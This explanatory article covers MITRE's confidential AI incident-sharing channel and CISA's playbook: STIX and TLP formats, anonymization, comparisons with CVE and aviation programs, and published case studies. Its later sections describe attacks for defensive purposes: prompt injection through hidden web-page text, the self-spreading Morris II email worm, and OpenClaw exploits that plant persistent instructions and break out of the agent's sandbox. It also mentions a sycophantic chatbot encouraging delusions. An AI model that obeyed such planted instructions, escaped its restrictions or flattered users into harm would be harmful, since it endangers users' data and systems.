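# MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative and CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook

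## What confidential sharing of AI incidents means

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is attacked, fails or contributes to harm. Two US bodies have set up voluntary ways for organizations to share information about such incidents without making it public. MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centers for the federal government, announced a channel called AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that coordinates efforts to protect critical infrastructure, published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies can give CISA information about attacks on AI systems and what the agency may do with it.

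Both arrangements address a problem that predates AI. An organization that has just been attacked knows how the intruder got in and what revealed the intrusion, but others who could use that information may not. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes the ShadowRay attacks, in which unknown attackers spent seven months exploiting a missing authorization check in Ray, a program that spreads AI computing jobs over many machines. Security scans did not flag the gap because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or an intended feature. The attackers could steal sensitive data and mine cryptocurrency on the hijacked machines, and estimates put the cost to users at almost $1 billion. If an early victim had described the traces of the intrusion to other Ray users, some of them might have been spared.

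But victims have good reasons to keep quiet. One is the risk to their reputation. Christina Liaghati of MITRE told IT Brew in *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024) that MITRE sanitizes and anonymizes what it receives so that companies can share without that worry. Another is product liability. At a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop on May 14, 2026, Sean McGregor, who directs the organization behind a public database of AI incidents, observed in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) that companies need records of their products' failures to improve them, but that safety data also bear on liability. An account precise enough to help defenders can also help attackers for as long as other organizations have the same weakness. At the same workshop, Turri (2026) proposed in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* a de-identified channel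 so that engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures in detail without fear of repercussions.

Confidential sharing is meant to pass on the useful details of an incident without the damaging ones. The operator of the channel usually knows who sent a report and can ask them questions, but removes the name and other identifying details before sharing the substance with others. This unattributed sharing differs from fully anonymous submission, where even the operator does not know the source and so has more trouble checking the report. People outside the group cannot see what is shared, so they have little evidence for judging whether the arrangement works.

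### Sharing, reporting and disclosure

Several other practices also put information about AI failures into circulation, and writers on the subject often use their names interchangeably.

A public incident database collects events that are already known. The best-known one for AI, the AI Incident Database, began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and held 6,173 reports by May 2026. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. The editors treat incidents as "harm events to individuals and society" (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Such a database is open to everyone, but it will tend to miss incidents that companies have kept private.

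Vulnerability disclosure covers weaknesses, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and later the public. The central public catalog is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which MITRE operates on CISA's behalf and which includes the missing check in Ray. Defenders can learn from a CVE entry what to fix, but not who was attacked or what the attackers did once inside.

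Incident reporting and incident sharing are the easiest pair to confuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced AI models, distinguished them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation to the NIST workshop. The presentation also covered incident response, which means containing an incident and recovering from it.

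| | Purpose | Timing | Direction | Main actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Continuous | Two-way or many-way | Industry, researchers, government |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After an incident, within a set window | One-way, typically from industry to an authority | Regulators, oversight bodies |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Two-way or many-way | Internal teams, affected parties |

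The main difference between reporting and sharing an incident is the direction in which information flows. A company that reports an incident to a regulator may hear nothing back, whereas a company that shares one expects to learn from the other participants in return. Reporting and sharing can also interfere with each other. The Forum warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations. If calling fellow security teams can start a legal deadline, lawyers will advise against it. The Forum has an interest in that argument, since it runs a sharing channel for its own members and takes no part in mandatory reporting, but the incentive it describes is real.

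The American AI schemes are both voluntary and confidential, but a mandatory system can also protect its sources. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the enforcement of reporting and the anonymity of reporters as separate design choices. It also lists other choices, including who receives the reports and whether a scheme covers near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Turri suggested a similar arrangement, with a compulsory repository under federal oversight alongside the de-identified channel, and pointed to aviation, where crews and companies can report confidentially.

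MITRE has held that sharing AI incidents requires more than one channel. In comments to NIST in February 2024, MITRE (2024) recommended community meetings where organizations discuss real incidents, fast anonymized exchange within a trusted group to gather enough cases for statistical analysis of risk, and public accounts of unusual attacks so that everyone can learn about new routes of attack.

### Attacks, misuse and malfunctions

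AI incidents come in three kinds, and a scheme built for one may not suit the others.

The first is an attack on an AI system. Liaghati and Baker (2024) give the example of two people in China who defeated the facial recognition protecting a local government's tax system. They bought photographs of real people on the black market and turned them into crude videos of heads moving, eyes blinking and mouths opening. They altered a cheap phone to present this footage as its live camera feed. The system accepted the faces, so the pair registered accounts in the victims' names. They used a shell company to issue false invoices that brought in $77 million.

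Misuse is different because the AI system may work exactly as designed while a person uses it to cause harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) gives the example of a government-backed group that opens many accounts with an AI provider and uses the model to run cyberattacks on others. A malfunction involves no attacker. Raunak and Cihon, who both work at NIST, mention a chatbot that agrees with its user so readily that it encourages delusions or self-harm.

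Their presentation groups misuse and malfunction together as "AI-induced" incidents and treats attacks separately, using CISA's definition of an attack. McGregor keeps all three separate but finds the boundary between misuse and attack unstable. He counts it as a security incident when a user gets a hosted model to fulfil a kind of request that its provider has forbidden. On that view, the group with many accounts misused the model if it simply complied, but committed a security breach if the group first had to get around a safeguard. Two companies could describe the same event differently and report it to different places.

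Companies also have more reason to talk about some of the three kinds than others. McGregor calls AI security technically and bureaucratically hard "but commercially simpler" because firms already cooperate against intruders, and a company that suffers a break-in can present itself as a victim. A company whose product failed on its own has no one else to blame, and its account of the failure may be used in a lawsuit. Voluntary channels will therefore probably receive many more reports of attacks than of malfunctions, whatever their rules allow. MITRE invites information about both accidents and attacks, while CISA's playbook covers only unauthorized events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, the systems it enables or creates, or the information stored on them.

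### The organizations

MITRE has about 10,000 employees and no owners or shareholders. It sells no products, may not lobby and does not compete with industry, which makes it easier for rival companies to trust it with embarrassing facts. However, it does much of its work for government. MITRE also runs the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program, which pools safety data from across aviation to find hazards before they cause accidents. This program is a closer model for confidential sharing than the public CVE list. MITRE (2024) cited both as precedents when it announced the AI scheme.

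ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, is MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI. Microsoft and MITRE launched the first version with other organizations in 2020 (MITRE, 2023). It is modeled on ATT&CK, an older MITRE catalog that security teams use for conventional cyberattacks. Attackers' goals are called "tactics" and their methods "techniques". For example, registering web domains for use in an attack is a technique under the tactic of resource development. ATLAS also holds countermeasures and case studies, including the tax fraud. MITRE now updates it monthly. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from the phase of work that ended with the April 2026 updates. Much of that work came from Secure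 AI, an industry-funded project at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which also launched AI Incident Sharing.

CISA works with companies and other governments through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), whose AI community, JCDC.AI, led the writing of the playbook. Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which its members run to exchange warnings about threats. The financial industry's center, FS-ISAC, took part in Secure AI. McGregor's tally of organizations that hold relevant data includes about 19 ISACs, 16 threat-intelligence groups and 23 incident-reporting bodies, compared with about seven that deal specifically with incidents involving AI or algorithms.

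### STIX and the Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams that exchange warnings need a common format and a common understanding of who may see what. For the format, many use Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard that the standards body OASIS maintains and that both people and software can read. OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)* describes three types of object. Domain objects represent concepts such as an attacker, a campaign or a warning sign. Observable objects record facts, such as a file or a network address. Relationship objects link the others to show how the parts of an attack connect.

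Suppose a bank discovers a web page with hidden text that tricks the bank's AI assistant into revealing customer data (prompt injection). In STIX, the bank would create an "indicator" containing the page's address, a second object for the technique, and an "indicates" relationship linking the first to the second. Another bank loads the file into its security software, which searches for visits to the page. If it finds one, the second bank can send back a "sighting", and the first learns that the attack has spread. An OASIS walkthrough describes the same process for ordinary malware. With data in this form, automated defenses can react in seconds instead of hours or days.

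MITRE based its AI incident format on STIX, which suits attacks better than malfunctions. When a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, there is no hostile address to block, and the useful lesson may be in how the developer trained or tested the model.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) sets the rules on who may see the file, using labels that show how far recipients may pass information on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, defines four labels in its standard, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The bank might first describe the attack to its AI supplier on a call marked TLP:RED, and nobody on the call could then repeat it to anyone else. Under TLP:AMBER, the supplier could tell colleagues and clients who need the information to protect themselves; a stricter variant, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, would keep it inside the supplier's own organization. TLP:GREEN would let the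 warning circulate among banks, but not in public. TLP:CLEAR places no limit on circulation, and CIRCL's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2*, a guide from Luxembourg's incident response center, gives the example of a security advisory on the internet.

The labels are a convention and depend on recipients to honor them. They also do not hide the sender. A TLP:AMBER message can include the bank's name, so a scheme that promises unattributed sharing has to remove the name separately.

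### Timeline to January 2025

- **About 2022:** Organizations in the ATLAS community begin to share incidents with one another. The date is approximate, and rests on MITRE's statement in October 2024 that its new scheme built on two years of such work.
- **November 2023:** The ATLAS community makes incident and vulnerability sharing its next focus. MITRE says the work has widened beyond security to matters such as reliability, safety, privacy and fairness.
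- **February 2, 2024:** MITRE tells NIST that ATLAS is working with industry and government to host "protected incident sharing exchanges".
- **June 11, 2024:** The Center for Threat-Informed Defense starts the Secure AI project, according to Sundar (2024), in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*.
- **During 2024:** CISA and its JCDC partners rehearse AI incidents in two tabletop exercises, hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. Participants in the second try out a draft of the playbook, as CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records.
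- **September 2024:** The first version of MITRE's incident sharing website goes live.
- **October 2, 2024:** MITRE publicly announces AI Incident Sharing, naming 16 organizations as collaborators on Secure AI.
- **January 2025:** CISA publishes the playbook, which draws on about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and partner countries who took part in the exercises.

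## How MITRE's AI Incident Sharing works

A bank whose AI assistant revealed customer data after reading hidden text on a web page can warn others by filling in a form on MITRE's public incident sharing site. MITRE accepts submissions from anyone, including organizations that haven't worked on the Secure AI project. It stores the bank's account in a protected database, removes sensitive and identifying details, and shares the result with a group of trusted recipients. It then considers the bank for membership in that group.

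MITRE has described these steps briefly in an announcement, a set of slides and a few blog posts. These leave out several rules that the bank's lawyers would want to see before the bank submitted an incident.

### What a company can submit

Liaghati told IT Brew that MITRE kept the number of required fields small to make sharing easier. That is a reasonable choice for a voluntary scheme, but the bank could complete the form and still omit what another bank needs to know. MITRE does not mention follow-up questions or any procedure for checking the accuracy of reports. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND stress in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that, after a report is made, somebody has to investigate, classify and analyze the incident before anyone can choose a remedy and see whether it works.

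The scheme accepts a wide range of incidents. Colter and colleagues call it a safe space for sharing "AI assurance" incidents. In slides for the launch, Liaghati and Baker break AI assurance into seven properties, including reliability, privacy and the absence of harmful bias. On that reading, the bank could also report a credit model that had started rejecting applicants from one neighborhood, even if no attacker was involved.

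Liaghati and Baker also asked for reports of successful red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. These are easier to admit to than real break-ins because nobody was harmed, but they still reveal a working attack. They resemble the near misses that other industries collect. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so a scheme that accepted only reports of actual harm would lose most of the available lessons.

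*FLARE-AI* (2026), which audited AI reporting forms and looked at MITRE's in July 2025, describes the scheme more narrowly, as a route for reporting "adversarial incidents". MITRE encouraged that impression when Liaghati explained the launch to IT Brew by citing a shortage of data on how AI systems are "attacked in the wild". A company whose chatbot malfunctioned without being attacked might conclude that the form didn't cover its incident.

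To report an incident confidentially, the company has to use the separate incident site, because the submission workflows that Cunningham and Dotter announced in May 2026 are for the public ATLAS knowledge base.

### The record

Colter and colleagues based the format on a STIX 2.1 bundle, a package that can hold many STIX objects. They name four kinds of information that can be vital to other defenders: the affected AI artifact, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident.

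In the bank's case, the artifact would be the language model behind the assistant, and perhaps the component that fetched the web page. The system would be the customer service application, and its users would include the people whose data leaked. The bank could describe the attacker by the page's address and the trick it contained, even without knowing who set it up. Under detection, the bank would say how it discovered the attack, perhaps through a customer's complaint or an odd log entry.

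Detection may be the most useful of the four to another bank because it shows staff what to look for, but it depends on evidence that many companies may not keep. If the reporting bank has no record of what its assistant read and sent out, it can report that data leaked but not how. Logging access to AI models is one of the countermeasures that the Secure AI project added to ATLAS, and Colter and colleagues credit Intel with emphasizing it.

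MITRE has also converted ATLAS into a STIX 2.1 bundle. An incident record could therefore point to the ATLAS entry for a technique such as prompt injection instead of describing the technique from scratch, and MITRE could count how often each one appears.

The entry for the affected system might need a lot of detail, as the ShadowRay attacks show. Liaghati and Baker report that the attacks exposed user passwords, private keys for logging in to servers, database credentials, and access tokens for services such as Slack, OpenAI and Stripe, among other things. An intruder could use each of these to get into another system, so another Ray user who saw the list would know to replace those credentials as well as fix Ray.

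*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a more detailed taxonomy of AI security incidents, with separate fields for the type of model, its intended use and the hardware it ran on. Intended use matters especially for accidents, because a model that performs well at one task may fail when a company gives it another. The taxonomy also gives vulnerabilities and incidents their own identifiers and links them, so that an analyst can see which incidents came from the same weakness. But each extra field would lengthen the form, which MITRE wanted to keep short.

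### Storage and anonymization

According to Liaghati and Baker, organizations share incidents with MITRE under a data sharing agreement. They do not explain how this fits with a form that anyone can use. The bank might accept the agreement by submitting the form, or it might have to sign a separate contract first. A large company can take weeks to approve a contract, and a warning about an attack in progress may be out of date by then.

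MITRE's public descriptions also omit the terms, including how long MITRE keeps an incident, whether the bank can withdraw it, and whether MITRE may use it in other research. Since MITRE wants to study trends across many incidents, it has a reason to keep the data for years.

It is also unclear whether government agencies can receive the shared incidents. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) describes the center behind the scheme as non-profit and privately funded, and Liaghati and Baker describe its membership as non-governmental. But MITRE as a whole works for federal agencies, and Colter and colleagues place incident sharing "at the intersection of the industry, government, and extended community". That wording would allow agencies to be among the recipients. A bank would want to know whether its regulator could be a recipient, and whether an agency could ask MITRE for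 the original account that names the bank.

A private agreement also cannot stop a court from ordering someone to produce documents. Stronger protection would have to come from statute, chiefly the 2015 Act. Concern about court-ordered disclosure is common in other fields. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law shielded those reports from discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents.

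Liaghati told IT Brew that MITRE sanitizes and anonymizes incidents before sharing them. The slides state only that the data "can be anonymized" for sharing with a trusted community. MITRE does not define either term, but sanitizing presumably means removing sensitive content such as customer records and passwords, while anonymizing means hiding who submitted the incident.

Removing names from a report may not hide who was involved. If the tax office in the facial recognition fraud had reported it in confidence, a recipient who read about $77 million in false invoices and a face-checking system on a tax website could probably have identified the office from news coverage, even if MITRE had deleted every proper noun. An accurate description of one of the most advanced AI models may also identify its developer, because few companies build them. MITRE could make the description vaguer, but then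 companies that use the model may not be able to tell whether the warning applies to them.

MITRE has not published a method for dealing with this problem, and the field has not settled on one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still lists privacy-preserving incident sharing among its suggested projects. It proposes work on anonymization, combining data from many incidents, and controlling access, so that companies can share details without exposing proprietary information about their models.

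### Who receives the incidents

MITRE promises only to consider an organization for membership in the receiving community after it submits an incident, though IT Brew said organizations get membership in exchange for a submission. MITRE does not state the criteria, who decides, whether members must keep contributing, or whether the companies that paid for Secure AI became members automatically.

MITRE has to select who gets access, because if one submission guaranteed entry, an attacker could invent an incident to read about other participants' weaknesses. But companies cannot see the selection rules, so they must submit a report without knowing whether they will get access in return. They also cannot tell who will read the report, because MITRE has not published a list of recipients.

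A requirement to submit first would also exclude organizations that have had no incident or have not noticed one, though many of them could use the warnings. They may be able to meet the requirement through red-teaming exercises, which a company can arrange at any time.

MITRE planned to give recipients trends across the whole database as well as individual accounts, and the slides include a "notional" dashboard, or mock-up, for displaying them. Liaghati told IT Brew that the aim was to let companies see beyond their own experience and decide which risks to deal with first. Trends reveal less about any one victim than a full account does, provided there are enough incidents, but a chart of hospital incidents would conceal very little if only three hospitals had reported.

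This part of the initiative was unfinished at launch. Liaghati and Baker asked organizations to test the submission system and to tell MITRE what information they wanted to receive. Seven months later, Sundar listed faster incident sharing as one of the project's four aims for 2025.

### Closed meetings

Companies can also share incidents in closed meetings. CISA's playbook mentions holding these under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it or who else attended. This fits MITRE's earlier advice to NIST that sharing AI incidents takes more than one channel.

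When the bank uses the form, only MITRE needs to know where the account came from, but in a meeting everyone in the room knows, and the bank has to trust them all not to reveal it. The meeting's rule lets listeners repeat what the bank said as long as they don't name it, which a TLP:RED label would not allow.

In return, the bank can discuss the incident with other security teams, who can ask what was in the logs or suggest an explanation the bank had missed. This should be especially useful for malfunctions, where the company may not yet understand what went wrong. But a company that missed the meeting learns nothing from it, and someone still has to write the incidents down in a common format before MITRE can count them.

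### The comparison with CVE and ASIAS

MITRE's two precedents for the scheme, the CVE list and the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), show that MITRE can manage shared safety data for a whole industry. All three programs differ in what contributors have to give up.

| | AI Incident Sharing | CVE | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Attacks on AI systems and accidents involving them | Publicly disclosed software flaws | Aviation data and safety information |
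| Holder | MITRE, in a protected database | MITRE, on behalf of CISA | MITRE, in a protected program |
| Readers | Recipients whom MITRE trusts | Everyone | Participants; the public sees some general findings |
| Reason to contribute | Possible access to other organizations' incidents | Credit for finders; a way for makers to tell customers what to fix | Comparison with the rest of the industry |
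| Flow | No figure in MITRE's announcement or its 2025 and 2026 updates | Tens of thousands of entries a year | Routine data from airline operations |

CVE is the weaker comparison because an entry does not require a victim to come forward. The person who found the flaw usually wants credit, and the product's maker wants customers to install the fix, so both gain from publicity. CVE's success is therefore little evidence that companies will confide in MITRE about their own break-ins.

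The two programs could still complement each other, because AI vulnerabilities do not fit neatly into CVE. Liaghati and Baker reported in 2024 that MITRE was working with the CVE board and an AI working group to clarify which AI vulnerabilities the list should cover. MITRE had also helped update a related catalog of weakness types, which gained an entry for software that fails to check the output of generative AI and an example of prompt injection. If a weakness in a model's behavior falls outside CVE, an incident record may be the first structured warning other users receive.

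ASIAS is a closer comparison, because there too MITRE holds sensitive data from competing companies. But much of what airlines contribute comes from equipment that records every flight, so analysts can look for dangerous patterns that no pilot noticed. MITRE's AI form collects one event at a time, and only after somebody has recognized it as an incident and decided to share it. A closer equivalent to the flight data would be a continuous supply of logs from companies that run AI systems. Those logs can contain customers' private conversations and trade secrets, so companies would be much harder to persuade to share them.

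### What a host without regulatory power gains and loses

Wei and Heim's nine case studies cover US nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that reporting systems run by agencies without regulatory power are generally non-punitive and aim at learning. Reporters may trust such agencies more because they cannot impose fines. Regulators may also have a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents if a rising count would make them seem to be failing.

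Their main example is another aviation program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but it handed ASRS to NASA, which is not a regulator. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA has agreed not to use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, an average of roughly 40,000 a year.

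NASA's neutrality is only part of the explanation. The FAA also agreed to give reporters some protection from punishment. MITRE cannot offer similar protection. The bank's regulator has not promised to ignore what the bank tells MITRE, and if the regulator learned of the leak some other way, the bank could not cite its submission as a reason for leniency.

The Federal Railroad Administration tried to copy ASRS with a confidential system for reporting close calls, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some of those left because they thought the system was ineffective. NASA's involvement and confidentiality therefore can't have been enough to make a reporting system succeed. Wei and Heim point to a lack of industry support, which the FAA had secured for ASRS by involving airlines and others early in the design.

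They doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines do. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models and training data. The FAA also runs some of aviation's voluntary programs with labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. MITRE did involve companies early, but mostly security firms and businesses that use AI, such as Citigroup, Verizon and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. The project's lists of collaborators from 2024 and 2026 both include Microsoft, but neither includes OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Banks and hospitals may well be easier to recruit, since many already exchange warnings about ordinary cyberattacks. They can describe how an AI system failed in use, but often only the developer can find out why.

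MITRE also cannot penalize a company for not reporting an incident, or order it to fix a fault that other members have warned about. In contrast, manufacturers submit an estimated 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the Food and Drug Administration's central database, because the law requires them to. Mandatory reporting can also change behavior. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the companies became more careful.

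Wei and Heim conclude that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because companies share less with people who can punish them. On that view, MITRE's lack of power to punish makes sense for a learning scheme, but other bodies would have to handle enforcement.

The study does not fit MITRE's scheme exactly. Its examples of hosts without regulatory power are government agencies such as NASA, whereas MITRE is a private organization. Wei and Heim also set aside security incidents, the kind that MITRE's scheme seems most likely to receive. An account of a successful prompt injection might help someone carry out an attack, which an account of a near collision would not. MITRE therefore has more reason than NASA to limit who can read its reports, although fewer organizations benefit if it does.

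ASRS also accepts reports from individuals, including pilots who disclose their own mistakes. MITRE lets anyone submit, but the reward goes to the submitter's organization, and data sharing agreements are signed by companies. An engineer at the bank who thought management was hiding the leak could fill in the form. MITRE has not said whether it would accept the report without the bank's consent, or whether it would keep the engineer's name from the bank.

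## What MITRE has published from shared incidents

MITRE has not identified any published incident as coming from its confidential channel. It also has not published how many incidents it has received, how many organizations are in the receiving group, or how many warnings it has sent them, so outsiders cannot tell how much the channel has been used.

MITRE also publishes ATLAS, an open catalog of attacks on AI, which has grown quickly over the same period. Its best-documented recent cases came from public security research rather than the incident-sharing channel.

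### Signs of use

Confidentiality explains why MITRE keeps the incidents themselves private, but not why it hasn't published totals, since a total identifies nobody. NASA's confidential aviation reporting system, for example, has a public count of its reports. The headline figures in the *2025 Impact Report* from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense include more than 1,100 researchers in 38 countries and 52 research projects in six years, but none of them cover AI incidents.

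Two other numbers could be mistaken for the size of the sharing group. In slides from December 2024, Liaghati and Baker described more than 150 organizations as "engaged in ATLAS" and using its tools. ATLAS is public, so a company can use it without reporting any incidents to MITRE. The impact report's "50+ organizations" are the center's members and the organizations that contributed data to any of its projects, including one on insider threats.

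The insider threat project also shows what MITRE could publish. Sundar (2026) explains in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* that security teams had no common language for sharing what they had seen insiders do without revealing where it happened. The center collected observations from several industries and published an open list of the techniques. MITRE has not released a similar list for AI, but one could show which techniques companies had reported in confidence, and how often, without describing any one victim.

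In December 2024, about three months after the website went live, Liaghati and Baker were still recruiting beta testers for it and had only a mock-up of the dashboard. MITRE was still asking readers to report incidents through the site in February 2026, but these invitations don't show that it gets many submissions.

For *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, researchers asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. Better information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The proposal is to "build" trusted sharing systems, which suggests that the participants did not think MITRE's channel had already met the need. This is only indirect evidence about MITRE's channel, because the participants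 had in mind a wider exchange that included both AI labs and government.

### Aims and results

MITRE's own plans are another way to judge progress. In May 2025, Sundar set four aims for the next phase of Secure AI, the project that launched the channel. In February 2026, Sundar published the aims for that year. A year after the first aims, Cunningham and Dotter described what the phase announced in 2025 had produced.

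| Aim set in May 2025 | Results listed in May 2026 | Place in the 2026 aims |
|---|---|---|
| Expand ATLAS | More than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 countermeasures and 20 case studies; monthly updates | Continues, with new work on detecting attacks |
| Speed up the sharing of anonymized incidents | A first Rapid Response Report; no figure for confidential sharing | Not listed |
| Produce AI vulnerability reports that others can reproduce | None listed | Vulnerability analysis appears among planned security tools |
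| Imitate attackers to test defenses | Guidance and first scripts, including prompt injection against company chatbots | Continues, among planned security tools |

The public catalog did well. For confidential sharing, the nearest result is the Rapid Response Report, which is a public document.

Their post is a short summary of achievements that also omits the vulnerability work, so the lack of a figure does not prove that nothing happened. The 2026 goals are more informative, because incident sharing was one of four goals in 2025 and was missing from the list nine months later. MITRE has not explained the change. It may regard the channel as finished and in routine use, or it may have received too few incidents to justify more investment.

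### The companies that pay for Secure AI

MITRE named 16 collaborators on Secure AI in October 2024 and 16 participants in May 2026. Ten organizations appear both times.

| | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Named in 2024 and 2026 | AttackIQ, Booz Allen Hamilton, Citigroup, CrowdStrike, Fujitsu, HCA Healthcare, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Standard Chartered, Verizon Business |
| Named only in 2024 | BlueRock, Cato Networks, Cloud Security Alliance, FS-ISAC, HiddenLayer, Intel |
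| Named only in 2026 | Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Siemens, Sopra Steria |

Other sources give slightly different totals. Colter and colleagues listed 15 partners in September 2024 and did not include the Cloud Security Alliance. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense counted 17 members for the 2025 phase, which it called its largest project ever.

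The project has kept most of its large companies and gained two banks, but it has lost FS-ISAC and the Cloud Security Alliance. Losing FS-ISAC may matter more than losing a single company, because FS-ISAC exists to pass warnings to its members across the financial industry. It could have passed MITRE's alerts to banks that had never heard of ATLAS. FS-ISAC may still receive incidents from MITRE, since organizations do not have to join Secure AI to use the channel.

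None of these lists is a membership list for the sharing group. Participant organizations fund the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's research and choose which projects to join. The center's project page, *Secure AI v1.0*, has separate headings for funders and non-profit participants, and then invites "data contributors" to share information about incidents. An organization could fund the research or report incidents without doing both. MITRE's launch announcement names the collaborators but describes the recipients of incidents only as a trusted community. Some collaborators probably belong to the sharing group too, but MITRE has not said which.

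### ShadowRay

Colter and colleagues used ShadowRay, the attacks on users of the Ray computing software, as their example of a new case study when the channel opened. The case came from public research. Liaghati and Baker link their slide on it to an article by the security company Oligo Security and give a cost estimate dated March 2024, six months before MITRE's incident site went live.

Users send Ray "jobs", which are programs to run on a group of machines. The missing check was in the interface that accepted these jobs. In Ray's default configuration, an attacker who could reach the interface could submit a program, and Ray would run it.

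MITRE's published accounts of ShadowRay cover well two of the four kinds of information it wants in a confidential report, the affected AI component and the affected system. They identify the faulty interface and list the kinds of data it exposed. The attackers are unknown. Neither Colter and colleagues nor Liaghati and Baker describe how any victim noticed the intrusion. An outside security company can find exposed machines by searching the internet, but the victim can usually explain better what looked wrong from the inside.

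Victims could also improve the estimate of the damage by sharing their cloud bills. A few bills would be a better starting point than either existing estimate. Liaghati and Baker put the financial impact at over $1 billion, a little above Colter and colleagues' figure, and thought the true cost was probably much higher by the time they spoke.

MITRE contributed a description of the attack in the vocabulary of ATLAS, so that security teams could compare it with others. It published three more case studies in the same update. One of them, the Morris II worm, was a demonstration. A malicious email contains instructions for an AI email assistant, which reads them while looking for material to use in a reply. The assistant then leaks personal data and copies the instructions into its automatic replies, which infect other people's assistants. Liaghati and Baker label Morris II an exercise and ShadowRay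 an incident, but both count as ATLAS case studies. The number of case studies can therefore rise because of more research as well as more attacks.

### The first Rapid Response Report

The first Rapid Response Report, which Cunningham and Dotter do not name, is almost certainly the investigation of OpenClaw that MITRE (2026) released on February 9. MITRE described the work as "rapid investigations" and called it the first in a broader series. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) thanked the Secure AI project lead for contributing, which fits Cunningham and Dotter's statement that Secure AI helped produce the report.

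OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's systems without continuous supervision. It often needs passwords and permission to run commands, so an attacker who controls it can do a great deal of harm. MITRE examined four cases, dated January 25 to February 3.

In the earliest incident, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet. The researcher could read passwords for connected services from a configuration file, and could gain full control of the agent's software container by typing requests into the agent's chat window.

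The next case involved skills, which are add-ons that OpenClaw users download from a shared registry. Researchers gave one skill a hidden malicious prompt that could make the agent run any code they chose. They also exploited weaknesses in an interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it registered more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

The other two attacks started from web pages. One needed a single click on a malicious link. The page changed the agent's settings, broke out of the agent's restricted environment and took over the computer, all in milliseconds. In the other, researchers at HiddenLayer hid instructions in a page by imitating OpenClaw's own control markers. An agent that read the page would run a script, which added instructions to its future prompts. From then on, the attacker could send it commands from a remote server.

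MITRE describes these four incidents as "reported by the AI security community". It credits all of them to security researchers and does not mention a victim who came forward, so the phrase does not appear to mean confidential submissions. HiddenLayer supplied material for ATLAS even though it is not on the current list of Secure AI participants.

The report appeared six days after the date of the latest case. For ShadowRay, about six months passed between the March cost estimate and MITRE's blog post. So MITRE has become much faster at analyzing public findings. Confidential reports would probably take longer, since staff must remove identifying details and may need to ask the victim questions.

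MITRE mapped the four cases to ATLAS, looked for steps that several attacks shared, and identified seven new techniques specific to OpenClaw. Prompt injection and changes to the agent's configuration were among the most common steps, so a company with limited time could start with those. For some of the attacks, MITRE recommended that a person approve risky actions before the agent takes them. For three techniques, including escape from the restricted environment, it listed countermeasures as still under investigation. Companies that ran OpenClaw might already have found a defense that worked, which they could share through a confidential channel.

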